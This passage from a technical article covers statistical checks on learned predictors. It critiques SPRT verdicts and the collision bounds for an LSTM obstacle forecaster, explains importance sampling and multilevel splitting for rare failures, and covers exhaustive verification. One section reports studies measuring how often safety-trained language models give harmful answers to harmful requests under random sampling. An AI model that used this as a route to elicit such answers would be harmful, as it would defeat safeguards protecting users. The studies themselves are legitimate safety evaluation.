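The optimisation engine found counterexamples for about 1,000 of the tasks, so the SPRT must have accepted more than 770 of these even at θ = 0.99. For one LSTM classifier, the property was that small changes to an input never change its label. The SPRT accepted 92 of its 94 tasks at the same threshold, although 50 of the 94 had a known counterexample. Both results can hold because a network can keep the right label for more than 99% of random changes and still fail for one that an optimiser finds. Acceptance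 at θ = 0.99 therefore does not show how the network behaves on inputs that someone has chosen to cause a failure.

Pham and colleagues did not adjust the error rates for the number of tests. A rate of 5% allows an average of up to 125 wrong verdicts per threshold, even if no network lies inside an indifference region. The actual number is smaller if most networks are far from the threshold.

More recent tools test a threshold in other ways. *BaB-prob* (2025) adds Gaussian noise to an input and checks whether a classifier keeps the correct label by the desired margin with at least a required probability. It uses branch and bound, splitting the problem into cases and bounding the probability in each until the answer is clear. In its experiments, the method still estimates the probabilities by simulation and gives the final decision with a stated confidence. Spieker and colleagues needed no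 hypothesis test for their small manufacturing model because PRISM could compute the probabilities in all 262,878 of their checks.

### When to use a test and when an interval

Every test has a drawback when the true probability is close to the threshold, and *On Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Model Checking* (Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues, 2014) classifies tests by that drawback. The SPRT may give a wrong verdict, and a test based on a confidence interval may give no verdict. A third class of tests always reaches a verdict and keeps to its error rate, but may take an extremely large number of runs.

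Any sound interval can be used as a test. As Budde and colleagues explain, the answer is "yes" if the whole interval is on the right side of the threshold, "no" if it is all on the wrong side, and "unknown" otherwise. For the earlier sample of 1,000 runs with 12 violations, the Clopper-Pearson interval for p was 0.62% to 2.09%, so the answer is "yes" for a limit of 3%, "no" for 0.5%, and "unknown" for 1%. We can have at least 95% confidence that all three answers are correct, because they are whenever the interval contains p.

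The SPRT is the better choice when a regulation or design fixes one threshold in advance and the user only needs to know whether a predictor passes. It is especially useful for screening many candidates, since it rejects the worst ones after a few runs. An interval is better for comparing predictors, or when the threshold may change.

The user needs a confidence sequence to get an interval from the runs of an SPRT, because the test does not fix the number of runs in advance. The SPRT also requires the user to be able to generate more runs whenever the test needs them. With a fixed set of recorded flights, the data may run out before the test reaches a limit, whereas the user can compute an interval from however many flights there are.

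## A complete application: an LSTM that predicts an obstacle's motion

Kurtz and Lin's study combines all the steps described so far. They train an LSTM to forecast an obstacle's motion, compute ellipsoids around the forecasts, sample random motions, test several thresholds with the SPRT, and bound the probability of a collision. They presented the work at the American Control Conference in July 2019.

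The study responds to a weakness of Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance (ORCA), a popular method for steering several drones or robots at once. ORCA assumes that every obstacle either stands still or follows the same avoidance rules as the drone. In a simulation, a drone using ORCA failed to avoid an obstacle that moved back and forth while drifting slowly downwards, but a drone using Kurtz and Lin's method learned the pattern and avoided it. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often their method succeeds where ORCA fails.

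### Learning during the flight

The network learns during the flight, so it needs no recordings from earlier flights. The software converts the observed positions into displacements and builds training examples that each have the first k displacements as input and the next m as the target. With a horizon of m = 10, 30 displacements give 20 examples. They range from k = 1, where displacement 1 is the input and displacements 2 to 11 are the target, to k = 20, where displacements 1 to 20 are the input and 21 to 30 are the target.

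The LSTM's hidden state has 20 entries. Each round of training takes 100 steps of Adam, a standard optimisation method, to minimise the Huber loss. This loss squares small errors but grows only linearly for large ones, so outliers count less. The network then receives the whole history and forecasts the next ten displacements. On a laptop, it made two forecasts per second. A round of training may not finish within one time step, so the software keeps two copies of the network. One copy trains while the other forecasts with the weights from the last completed round.

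Kurtz and Lin compared the LSTM with a simple recurrent network and with Gaussian process regression, a statistical method for fitting smooth curves. The Gaussian process failed to predict oscillations accurately, and the LSTM was slightly more precise than the simple network, especially around sharp corners. They based the comparison on plots of individual paths and reported no average errors or repeated runs.

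### From repeated dropout to ellipsoids

The network returns one path per forecast, with no estimate of uncertainty. To estimate the uncertainty, Kurtz and Lin use dropout, which sets randomly chosen entries in the network to zero. Developers normally use dropout only in training, to keep a network from relying too much on any single entry. Kurtz and Lin also apply it during forecasting, repeating each forecast many times with different entries set to zero. Within one forecast, the same entries stay at zero for the whole history. They set the dropout parameter to 0.9, which they define as the probability of keeping an entry. Because a displacement has only two coordinates, about 19% of the sample forecasts lack at least one coordinate throughout the history.

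For each future step k, the software calculates the mean μ_k and the covariance matrix Σ_k of the sampled displacements. The forecast position is the last observed position plus the sum of the means:

p̂_{n+k} = p_n + μ_1 + … + μ_k

The ellipsoid e_k is centred at this position. It takes its shape from the covariance Σ_k and is just large enough to contain probability γ under a Gaussian distribution with that covariance. In the plane, the ellipsoids are ellipses.

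These ellipses show only how much the samples disagree. If all the samples make the same mistake, the ellipse is small and in the wrong place. Kurtz and Lin acknowledge that dropout gives only a lower bound on the model's uncertainty, so they check the ellipses by sampling.

The formula has another weakness, which they do not discuss. The position after ten steps is the sum of ten displacements, but Σ_10 describes only the spread of the tenth. Suppose half of the samples forecast a speed of 0.9 metres per step and the other half 1.1. The tenth displacement then has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. But after ten steps the sampled positions are 9 and 11 metres away, with a standard deviation of one metre, so the ellipse is ten times too short in that direction. To correct this, one can add up the displacements within each sample before calculating the spread of the resulting positions. Regions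 should generally grow with the horizon. In *Two-step dynamic obstacle avoidance*, an LSTM repeatedly forecast one step ahead for 100 steps, and its error increased with the forecasting time.

The statistical check remains valid despite both weaknesses, because it counts how often the obstacle actually stays inside the ellipses.

### The Markov chain and the property

For the check, Kurtz and Lin replace the real obstacle with a Markov chain. Its state is the list of all displacements so far, which is empty at the start. At each step the obstacle changes each of its two coordinates by −1, 0 or 1, which gives nine possible moves, each with probability 1/9.

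Every state has the label "good" or "bad", and the property is

P≥θ [ G≤20 good ]

It holds if all states in the first 20 steps are good with a probability of at least θ.

The study defines "good" in two ways. In the formula, a state is good if the last m positions all lie in the ellipses that the network forecast m steps earlier. In a figure caption, a state is good if the latest position lies within the last prediction, which suggests a one-step forecast. The two definitions agree for m = 1 but can differ greatly for longer horizons. Suppose the network predicts the same region for every future step, a circle with a radius of 1.5 cells around the obstacle's current position. The next position always lies inside the circle, so every state is good under the caption's definition. But after ten random moves, the obstacle is inside the circle only 19% of the time, so under the formula with m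 = 10, the probability that a state is good is at most 19%.

The text gives no value of m for the check. Using 10, as in the simulations, would make little sense. Under the formula, the last forecast that counts in a 20-step run would be made after ten displacements, but the first training example requires eleven, so every forecast in the check would come from an untrained network. The check therefore probably used a shorter horizon or the caption's definition. In either case, the verdicts do not establish that a ten-step forecast is reliable.

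The choice of 20 steps also affects the meaning of q. Kurtz and Lin want to know the probability that one forecast holds for its whole horizon, but the property requires every forecast in the run to hold, so q is a cautious estimate of that probability. The estimate gets worse as the number of steps grows, whereas Kurtz and Lin suggest that it is good if the number is large enough. If each forecast has an independent 1% chance of failing, all forecasts hold in 82% of runs of 20 steps, 37% of runs of 100 steps, and almost no runs of 1,000 steps.

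### The sixteen verdicts

Kurtz and Lin ran the SPRT with α = β = 0.1 and a half-width of 0.05, at four thresholds and four noise variances σ². The table's last column shows the range of q that follows from the verdicts.

| Noise variance | θ = 0.75 | θ = 0.80 | θ = 0.85 | θ = 0.90 | Range of q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | accepted | accepted | rejected | rejected | 0.75 to 0.90 |
| 0.001 | accepted | accepted | accepted | rejected | 0.80 to 0.95 |
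| 0.01 | accepted | accepted | accepted | accepted | above 0.85 |
| 0.05 | accepted | accepted | accepted | accepted | above 0.85 |

With a half-width of 0.05, the two verdicts place q between 0.75 and 0.90, rather than between 0.80 and 0.85 as one might conclude without noise. Each verdict has an error rate of about 10%, so we can have roughly 80% confidence in the wider range.

The study does not report the number of runs. At these settings, the test needs only about 40 runs on average for θ = 0.90 and about 90 for θ = 0.75, even at the least favourable value of q. A larger fixed sample of 1,000 runs would also have been practical. At two forecasts per second, a run of 20 steps takes ten seconds if training keeps pace, so 1,000 runs take less than three hours. With q near 0.80, they would give a 95% interval of about ±2.5 percentage points, and the same runs could be used for all four thresholds.

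θ is a threshold for success, so the upper bound on the probability of mispredicting the obstacle's motion should be 1 − θ, or 20% for the highest accepted θ. Kurtz and Lin describe θ itself as this bound, which would allow a misprediction in 80% of cases, but their collision bounds correctly use 1 − θ. Because of the indifference region, the verdict supports only a bound of 25%.

### Why noise appears to help

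The number of accepted thresholds rises with the noise, and Kurtz and Lin conclude that noise improves the quality of the predictions. However, the ranges in all four rows overlap between 0.85 and 0.90, so all sixteen verdicts would be permissible if q were 0.87 at every noise level. Still, the order of the verdicts is some evidence of a real trend. If noise had no effect and each verdict came from separate runs, the two rejections at 0.90 and the one at 0.85 would all fall in the least noisy rows with a probability of 1/6 × 1/4, or about 4%.

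Even if q does rise, the forecasts need not be more accurate. As with the pedestrian predictors whose ellipses contained too many positions, a wider region can raise the success probability without any improvement in the forecast. In this check the effect is especially strong, because the past contains no information about the next move. If the ellipse for the next step contains eight of the nine possible cells, the step succeeds with a probability of 8/9, however well the network has learned. If each run had just three steps at which the ellipse left out one cell, q could be at most

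(8/9)³ = 70%

A q above 0.75 therefore requires ellipses that contain all nine cells at almost every step. A circle around the obstacle's present position whose radius grows by 1.5 cells per step requires no network and always contains the true position, so it would pass at every threshold under both definitions of "good".

Small changes in the network's uncertainty estimate can determine whether an ellipse contains all nine cells. If the ellipse is a circle around the present position, it contains all nine once the samples' standard deviation in each direction reaches 0.47 cells for γ = 0.99, or 1.20 cells for γ = 0.5. The study gives no value of γ for the check, although it uses both values in other simulations.

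The noise has a standard deviation of at most 0.22 cells. It does not widen the ellipses directly, because Kurtz and Lin's algorithm draws the noise for the forecast once and uses it for all the dropout samples. It can still change the spread among the samples through training, because noisy examples produce different weights. To show whether the ellipses became wider, Kurtz and Lin would have to report the ellipses' area and the distance between forecast and true position at each noise level.

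### Is random motion the worst case?

Uniform random motion has no patterns to learn, so Kurtz and Lin expect the network to perform at least as well on real obstacles. They state this as a remark, without proof.

A counterexample is an obstacle that moves one cell to the right at each of ten steps and then reverses. With a one-step horizon, all nine training examples have the same target, so the network learns to forecast another move to the right. Its dropout samples probably agree closely, which makes the ellipse small. At the reversal, the obstacle is two cells from its forecast position and outside any ellipse that extends less than two cells from its centre. If every run contains such a reversal, q is zero. A randomly moving obstacle is easier to keep inside the ellipse, because varied training examples tend to make the samples disagree and the ellipse larger.

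The claim is also wrong for a more general reason. Under uniform motion, all 9²⁰ sequences of moves are equally probable, so p is the average of their violation probabilities. Unless these probabilities are all equal, at least one sequence has a violation probability above p, so uniform motion is not the worst case.

The check was very unlikely to reveal this problem, because only about one random run in four billion starts with ten identical moves followed by a reversal. A better design would draw the direction and time of the reversal at random in every run and report q separately for steady, reversing and random motion. It would also use more than nine possible moves. Kurtz and Lin note that the grid must be fine enough, but their example does not include an obstacle that suddenly moves two cells in one step.

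### From mispredictions to collisions

The drone uses the ellipses to choose its velocity. A velocity obstacle is the set of velocities that would lead to a collision within a given time. Kurtz and Lin's version, the nonlinear probabilistic velocity obstacle (NPVO), accounts for uncertain forecasts and obstacles that do not move in a straight line. Their algorithm excludes velocities that would take the drone into an ellipse within the next m steps, then chooses the remaining velocity closest to the drone's preferred velocity.

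The written algorithm needs a correction before any bound follows. Suppose the drone and the obstacle cannot collide if they are at least a distance r apart. The algorithm for one obstacle excludes a velocity only if the whole disc of radius r around the drone would lie inside an ellipse. If the ellipse is smaller than the disc, this rule excludes no velocity, not even one that leads to a head-on collision. The proof requires the algorithm to exclude a velocity as soon as any part of the disc touches an ellipse. The algorithm for several obstacles leaves out the disc completely. With the stricter rule in both cases, the bounds follow from two shared assumptions:

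1. Each forecast is correct with a probability of at least θ, meaning that the obstacle stays inside its ellipses at all m steps.
2. The drone can always find a velocity that avoids all the ellipses.

**One drone and one obstacle.** The drone stays outside the ellipses, so a collision can happen only if the obstacle leaves them. This has a probability of at most

1 − θ

The proof does not require independence. Strictly, it applies to a drone that keeps its velocity for m steps, whereas the algorithm chooses a new velocity at every step. When the velocity changes at every step, each forecast only has to hold for one step. The caption's definition of "good" fits this case exactly, because 20 good states in a row mean that no collision occurs in 20 steps.

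**Two drones that avoid each other.** If either drone forecasts the other correctly, it avoids the other's true position. A collision therefore requires both forecasts to be wrong. Kurtz and Lin multiply the two probabilities:

(1 − θ)²

They justify this by pointing out that the drones make their forecasts separately and without knowledge of each other's forecasts. But separate calculations can have related errors. Both drones may use the same kind of network and fly through the same gust of wind, and each may swerve because the other has swerved. If the two failures have a correlation of 0.3 and a probability of 20% each, both happen together with a probability of

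0.2² + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 8.8%

instead of 4%. Without any assumption about independence, the bound is again 1 − θ, because two failures cannot occur together more often than either one occurs.

**One drone and N obstacles.** Here N counts the obstacles and not the steps. The drone is safe if all N forecasts are correct. Kurtz and Lin treat the forecasts as independent because a separate network makes each one, and conclude that all of them are correct with a probability of at least θᴺ. The probability of a collision is then at most

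1 − θᴺ

The bound still holds if errors tend to occur together, because more runs then have no error. It fails if errors tend to occur in different runs. For example, if exactly one of five obstacles makes an unexpected move in each run, each forecast can be correct 80% of the time even though every run contains a wrong forecast. Without independence, we can still use the union bound, which limits the probability of at least one error to N(1 − θ).

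**N drones that all avoid each other.** There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs of drones. Within each pair, at least one forecast is correct with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − θ)² = 2θ − θ²

If this were independent for all pairs, the probability of any collision would be at most

1 − (2θ − θ²)^(N(N−1)/2)

The formula assumes independence both within pairs and between them. Independence between pairs is doubtful because pairs share drones. If one drone turns unexpectedly, all the others may mispredict it at the same moment. If we assume independence only within pairs, the union bound gives N(N − 1)/2 × (1 − θ)², and if we assume no independence at all, it gives N(N − 1)/2 × (1 − θ).

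The following table gives the results for five obstacles or five drones. Only the values for θ = 0.75 are relevant, because the verdicts without noise do not support a higher θ.

| Situation | Kurtz and Lin's bound, θ = 0.80 | θ = 0.75 | No independence, θ = 0.80 | θ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One drone, one obstacle | 20% | 25% | 20% | 25% |
| Two drones | 4% | 6% | 20% | 25% |
| One drone, five obstacles | 67% | 76% | no useful bound | no useful bound |
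| Five drones | 34% | 48% | no useful bound | no useful bound |

The actual probability of a collision may be much lower than any of these figures, because an obstacle that leaves its ellipse usually still has to come close to the drone to hit it. However, θ comes from obstacles that move at random and ignore the drone. The motion of drones that avoid each other follows a different distribution, so the check would have to be repeated with several interacting drones before its θ could be used in the second and fourth rows.

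The second assumption also becomes harder to satisfy as θ rises, because larger ellipses contain the obstacle more often but leave the drone fewer safe velocities. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) similarly note in *Robust Predictive Motion Planning by Learning Obstacle Uncertainty* that planning for an obstacle's worst-case motion can leave the planner without a feasible path. Their method therefore learns the obstacle's uncertainty while the robot is operating. If the drone finds no safe velocity in a share u of situations, the bound for one obstacle rises from 1 − θ to 1 − θ + u. Kurtz and Lin do not measure u, but a check could include it by counting the lack of a safe velocity as a violation in the same runs.

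In practice, θ must be much higher than in the table of verdicts. To keep the probability of a collision with any of five obstacles at or below 5%, θ must be at least 98.98% if errors are independent and 99% without that assumption. The assumption matters much more for five drones that avoid each other, where Kurtz and Lin's formula requires only 92.8% but the bound without any independence requires 99.5%. Showing with 95% confidence that a forecast fails in at most 0.5% of runs takes 598 runs without a violation.

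## Estimating rare failures

A drone that makes two forecasts per second makes 7,200 in an hour. If each forecast has a 0.5% probability of failing, an average of 36 fail per hour. Even at a probability of one in a million, one fails about every 139 hours on average. Plain sampling, in which every run is drawn from the distribution D, needs very many runs to check a limit that small on the failure probability.

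### The cost of plain sampling

The zero-violation rule requires about three million runs without a violation to support an upper limit of one in a million on the violation probability at 95% confidence. Kurtz and Lin's predictor takes about ten seconds per run, so this would take nearly a year on one laptop.

Estimating p takes even longer than supporting a limit. The relative standard error of the estimate (its standard error divided by p) is

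√((1 − p) / (np))

When p is small, estimating it with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100/p runs, which contain 100 violations on average. If p is one in a million, that means 100 million runs, or about 32 years on the laptop. Importance sampling and multilevel splitting require fewer runs because they make violations more frequent and then correct the estimate for that change.

### Importance sampling

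Let P(x) be the probability of a run x under D, and let V(x) be 1 if the run contains a violation and 0 if it does not. For any other distribution Q that can produce every violating run that D can produce,

p = Σ P(x) V(x) = Σ Q(x) · [P(x) / Q(x)] · V(x)

The right-hand side is an average over runs from Q. The sampler can therefore draw from a Q in which violations are frequent and give each violating run the weight w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), called the likelihood ratio. A violating run that is 1,000 times as probable under Q as under D counts as a thousandth of a violation. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs, and on average it equals p. For continuous quantities such as sensor noise, densities replace the probabilities.

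For example, a standard Gaussian variable exceeds 5 with a probability of 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. Plain sampling needs about 3.5 × 10⁸ draws to estimate this with a relative standard error of 10%. If the sampler shifts the mean from 0 to 5, about half of the draws exceed 5, and the weight of a draw x is

w(x) = e^(12.5 − 5x)

A draw of 5.2 counts as 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ and a draw of 6 as 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, while a draw of 4.7 counts as zero because it is not a violation. Over draws from Q, the average of V(x)w(x)² is e²⁵ times the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds 10. This is 5.49 × 10⁻¹³, or 6.68 times p². The relative variance of a single draw is therefore 5.68, and about 570 draws give a relative standard error of 10%.

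The same calculation applies to the predictor that averages ten displacements. With independent noise, its forecast error has a standard deviation of 0.316 metres, so five standard deviations are 1.58 metres. Adding 0.158 metres to each of the ten displacement errors shifts the mean of the forecast error to this limit. The right shift is easy to find here because the forecast error is a sum. For an LSTM, the user must first find which histories and noise patterns lead to large errors.

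### Failures that the shift misses

Now suppose that a value below −4 is also a violation, for example because the drone tolerates less error on that side. Such a value has probability 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, so p is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. A sampler that has shifted the mean to 5 produces a value below −4 only about once in 10¹⁹ draws. After 570 draws, its estimate will be about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, which is too low by a factor of about 110, even though the calculated relative standard error will be only about 10%.

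The method is still correct on average, because a draw below −4 would have a weight of more than 10¹⁴. But the sampler calculates the standard error only from the draws it has made, so a region it has never reached adds nothing to that error. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, and warn that it can cause huge weights or a collapsed estimate even when Q produces many violations.

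If the user knows both regions, the sampler can draw half of the runs from a Gaussian centred at 5 and half from one centred at −4, and use the density of this mixture in the weights. To guard against unknown regions, the user can draw a share α of the runs from D itself, so that no weight exceeds 1/α. But runs that fall in an unknown region remain about as rare as in plain sampling, so the sampler may still miss that region.

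The Clopper-Pearson interval does not apply to weighted runs. If 285 of the 570 draws exceed 5, it gives an interval of about 46% to 54%, but only for the violation probability under Q. Users usually put the weighted values into the normal formula instead. The resulting interval can be far off if a few large weights dominate the sum.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting doesn't require a new distribution. It approaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. Let R be the largest forecast error in a run. An error of more than 2 metres must also exceed 0.5 metres and 1 metre, so

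Pr(R > 2) = Pr(R > 0.5) × Pr(R > 1 | R > 0.5) × Pr(R > 2 | R > 1)

The vertical bar means "given that". The sampler estimates the three factors one after another:

1. Draw 10,000 runs from D. Suppose R exceeds 0.5 metres in 500 of them, which gives a first factor of 5%.
2. Copy these 500 runs at random until there are 10,000 again.
3. Change each copy in small steps. In each step, redraw one noise value from its distribution under D and run the predictor again. Keep the change only if R is still above 0.5 metres. After enough steps, the copies are close to a fresh sample of runs with an error above 0.5 metres.
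4. Count the runs in which R exceeds 1 metre. If there are 200, the second factor is 2%.
5. Copy and change these 200 in the same way, now keeping R above 1 metre. If R exceeds 2 metres in 100 of the resulting runs, the third factor is 1%.
6. Multiply the factors: 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵.

If the runs at each level were independent, the relative standard error would be about 13%. Plain sampling needs about six million runs for the same accuracy. But with 100 changes per copy, the two rounds of changes in step 3 add two million runs of the predictor, so the method reduces the total number of runs by a factor of three rather than 200.

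The method requires an error that increases gradually, because a yes-or-no outcome would not show which runs are closest to a violation. It can also miss a failure region. For example, if 1-metre errors usually come from sensor noise but 2-metre errors come from a rare sudden turn, small changes to noisy runs may never produce the turn.

### Splitting applied to neural networks

In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) used an adaptive version of multilevel splitting, which chooses the levels from the data. At each level, they kept the 10% of samples closest to a violation, so almost every factor in the estimated probability was 0.1. They preferred splitting to importance sampling because importance sampling tends to work poorly when there are many input variables.

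Webb and colleagues' main test used a small network with six inputs that classifies whether two cars will collide. Exhaustive methods had already shown that 172 of 500 properties could be violated and that the other 328 always held. The team ran splitting with 10,000 samples and 1,000 changes per sample at each level, and compared the results with 10 billion plain samples. Both methods correctly returned zero for all 328 properties that always held. Plain sampling found no violation for eight of the other 172, while splitting found at least one for each. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds and a plain run about 3 minutes.

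They also tested image classifiers, the largest with about two million parameters. For this network, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate, while five million plain samples took about an hour. The two methods agreed wherever violations were common enough to compare them.

The error bars in these experiments show the variation between 30 repeated runs of the algorithm, so they do not include any bias that all the runs share. In theory, the estimate is unbiased if the sampler draws perfectly from each level and the error has a continuous distribution. In practice, copied samples remain partly similar to their originals, and Webb and colleagues found some bias for rarer events when they kept 25% or 50% of samples per level instead of 10%.

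If no violations exist, the algorithm would never finish, so it stops and returns zero once its running estimate falls below a chosen minimum. In one experiment this minimum was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. A result of zero there does not establish with any stated confidence that p is below 10⁻¹⁰⁹, because the copies may have missed a failure region. If the algorithm does find a violation, that input proves the property can fail.

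One way to avoid missing a region of violations is to prove where they cannot occur. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019) first computes a set of inputs that contains every violation and possibly some harmless inputs, then uses importance sampling to estimate the violation probability.

### Rare outputs of language models

A language model is also a sequence predictor that maps a history of tokens (words or parts of words) to probabilities for the next one. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, generated random inputs and estimated how often a model's most probable next token was a particular rare one. As in the obstacle check, the input was random and the network was deterministic.

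The experiments used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions, such as random English words or pieces of Python code. Reference probabilities came from about 4.3 billion samples per distribution and model, and the targets were up to 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 samples, too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

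Two of the methods use importance sampling. The gradient method calculates how strongly each input token raises the target's score and samples tokens with a stronger effect more often, treating each position separately. The random-walk method changes one token at a time and favours whole inputs with a high target score, so it can also find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together.

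The other two methods extrapolate from the network's internal values, so they don't need to find an input that produces the target. The simpler one fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The second, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each sample's internal values into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but the result is accurate only if the two parts are independent.

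Wu and Hilton scored an estimate p̂ by the loss

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high a loss of 1.4. The table gives the average over the eight distributions.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian fit | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
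| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, gradient | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best at every model size. The gradient method was better on the smallest model and the random walk on the largest, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models. However, several methods often returned an estimate of zero, for which the loss is infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted all estimates with a curve fitted to the reference probabilities. A user with a new model would not have those probabilities.

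Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a loss that remains finite at zero and so needs no such adjustment. They also tested a splitting method that works on the network's internal values. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting was best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, quadratic logit decomposition, which tends to overestimate, did better than splitting. The importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. That is the most dangerous error in a safety check, so Wu and Hilton's ranking is not a sufficient basis for choosing a method.

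Even the reference probabilities are uncertain. As Parulekar and Liu point out, a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so its estimated probability has a relative standard error of about 48%.

### Rare outputs from a fixed input

Other studies fix the input and sample the model's output tokens at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always output the most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

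One method estimates the probability of rare harmful answers from fewer samples. It changes the model's internal values so that harmful answers become more common, then weights each answer by its likelihood ratio. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, it matched the results of plain sampling. Mixing the changed model with the original at each token can keep the weights finite, but the bound is loose. With equal shares, the weight is at most 2 per token, or 2¹⁰⁰ for an answer of 100 tokens.

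The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful answer, so it barely tests the smallest estimates. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate was 5 × 10⁻¹², which no practical number of plain samples could confirm. The highest estimate among 25 rewordings of the same request was 1.5 × 10⁻³, about 300 million times as high. As with obstacle motion, a precise estimate for one input may therefore be a poor guide to the probability for others. The estimates also depend on an automatic judge, which labelled answers as harmful or harmless. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, the estimate cannot distinguish a true probability of 10⁻⁵ from one of 10⁻⁹.

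Yang and colleagues instead train a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often. They tested more than 300 events with known reference probabilities, some as low as 10⁻⁹. For events that required certain tokens and had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of repeated estimates for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ were within a factor of about 16 of the true value, on average across events. This is precise enough to distinguish a probability of 10⁻⁸ from 10⁻⁵, but not from 10⁻⁷.

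In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) split unfinished texts into weighted copies as the model generates them. Suppose there are 100 unfinished texts, each with a weight of 0.01, and four of them look likely to lead to the rare event. The sampler draws 50 copies from these four and 50 from the other 96. The copies in each group share its weight equally, so each copy in the first group has a weight of 0.04/50 = 0.0008 and each copy in the second has a weight of 0.96/50 = 0.0192. The model continues every copy separately, and the sampler regroups them at the next checkpoint. The estimate is the total weight of the texts in which the event occurs.

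Step-by-step changes are unnecessary because the copies diverge as the model continues them at random. The same method would suit an obstacle simulator that generates motion one step at a time. The sampler could copy unfinished paths that seem likely to lead to a large forecast error, such as those that have just begun a sharp turn.

### Guarantees and error estimates

Most of these methods provide an error estimate but no sound confidence interval.

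| Method | What holds for a finite sample | Usual error estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Sound interval for p | Clopper-Pearson interval |
| Importance sampling | Correct on average if Q covers every violation | Standard error from the observed weights |
| Splitting with changed copies | Correct on average only under ideal sampling | Variation between repeated runs |
| Liu and colleagues' splitting | Correct on average for any grouping | Normal approximation for many texts |
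| Methods based on internal values | Depends on the fitted distribution or assumed independence | Comparison with known probabilities |

(Wu and Hilton's random-walk method is correct on average only approximately, because the walk only approximates Q.)

If an estimate p̂ is never negative and equals p on average, Markov's inequality gives a lower bound on p. The probability that p̂ is at least 20 times p is at most 5%, so p is greater than p̂/20 with 95% confidence. This bound can show that a predictor is too dangerous, but not that it is safe, because the sampling may have missed most of the violations.

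An upper limit on p requires a proven maximum for the weights of all violating runs. In the example where only values above 5 are violations, no weight can exceed e^(−12.5), or 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. Okamoto's bound, in Hoeffding's general form, then applies to values between zero and this maximum. About 31,000 draws give a sound 95% interval of plus or minus 10% of p, compared with about 2,200 draws for the normal approximation. For an LSTM, the user rarely knows such a maximum, because it depends on where all the violations are. Drawing a share α of the runs from D gives a maximum of 1/α, but this is far too large to be useful when p is small.

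The user can still add plain runs to check for missed failure regions. In the example with violations on both sides, about 94,000 plain runs would have a 95% chance of containing at least one violation, and finding one would show that an estimate of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ is probably far too low. If none of the 94,000 runs contains a violation, they support an upper limit of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Any smaller figure depends on the assumption that the sampler has found all the important failure regions.

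## What exhaustive verification proves and what sampling misses

Exhaustive verification can prove that a predictor has no failures on a stated set of inputs. The verifier calculates bounds on the network's possible outputs for the whole set, rather than testing the inputs one by one. Sampling can never prove that there are no failures, even if none has been observed, because the failing inputs may not have been sampled yet.

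### A proof over every input in a box

The set is usually an input box around a recorded history, for example all histories in which each of the 20 coordinates differs from the recorded value by at most 0.1 metres. The user might want to prove that, for every history in this box, the forecast stays within one metre of the true position at all ten steps. The true future positions are fixed numbers in this claim. If the user doesn't know them, the proof can only bound how far the noise moves the forecast, unless the user adds a second set containing every future the obstacle might take.

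A recurrent network uses the same weights at each step, so the verifier first unrolls it into an ordinary network with one copy of the recurrent layer per observation. It then computes limits for the values in the first copy, uses them to compute limits for the second, and continues to the output. A network with two observations and a single hidden value shows how this works:

h₁ = max(0, x₁)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − h₁)

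y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose x₁ lies between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1, and the user wants to prove that the output y never exceeds 1.2.

Interval arithmetic tracks only the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 1, x₂ − h₁ between −1 and 1, and h₂ between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This limit is too high. A large h₁ makes h₂ small, so they cannot both be 1, but the intervals don't record that connection.

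Linear bounds preserve part of it. For values of v between −1 and 1, max(0, v) never exceeds the straight line (v + 1)/2. With v = x₂ − h₁, this gives

y ≤ h₁ + (x₂ − h₁ + 1)/2 = (h₁ + x₂ + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5

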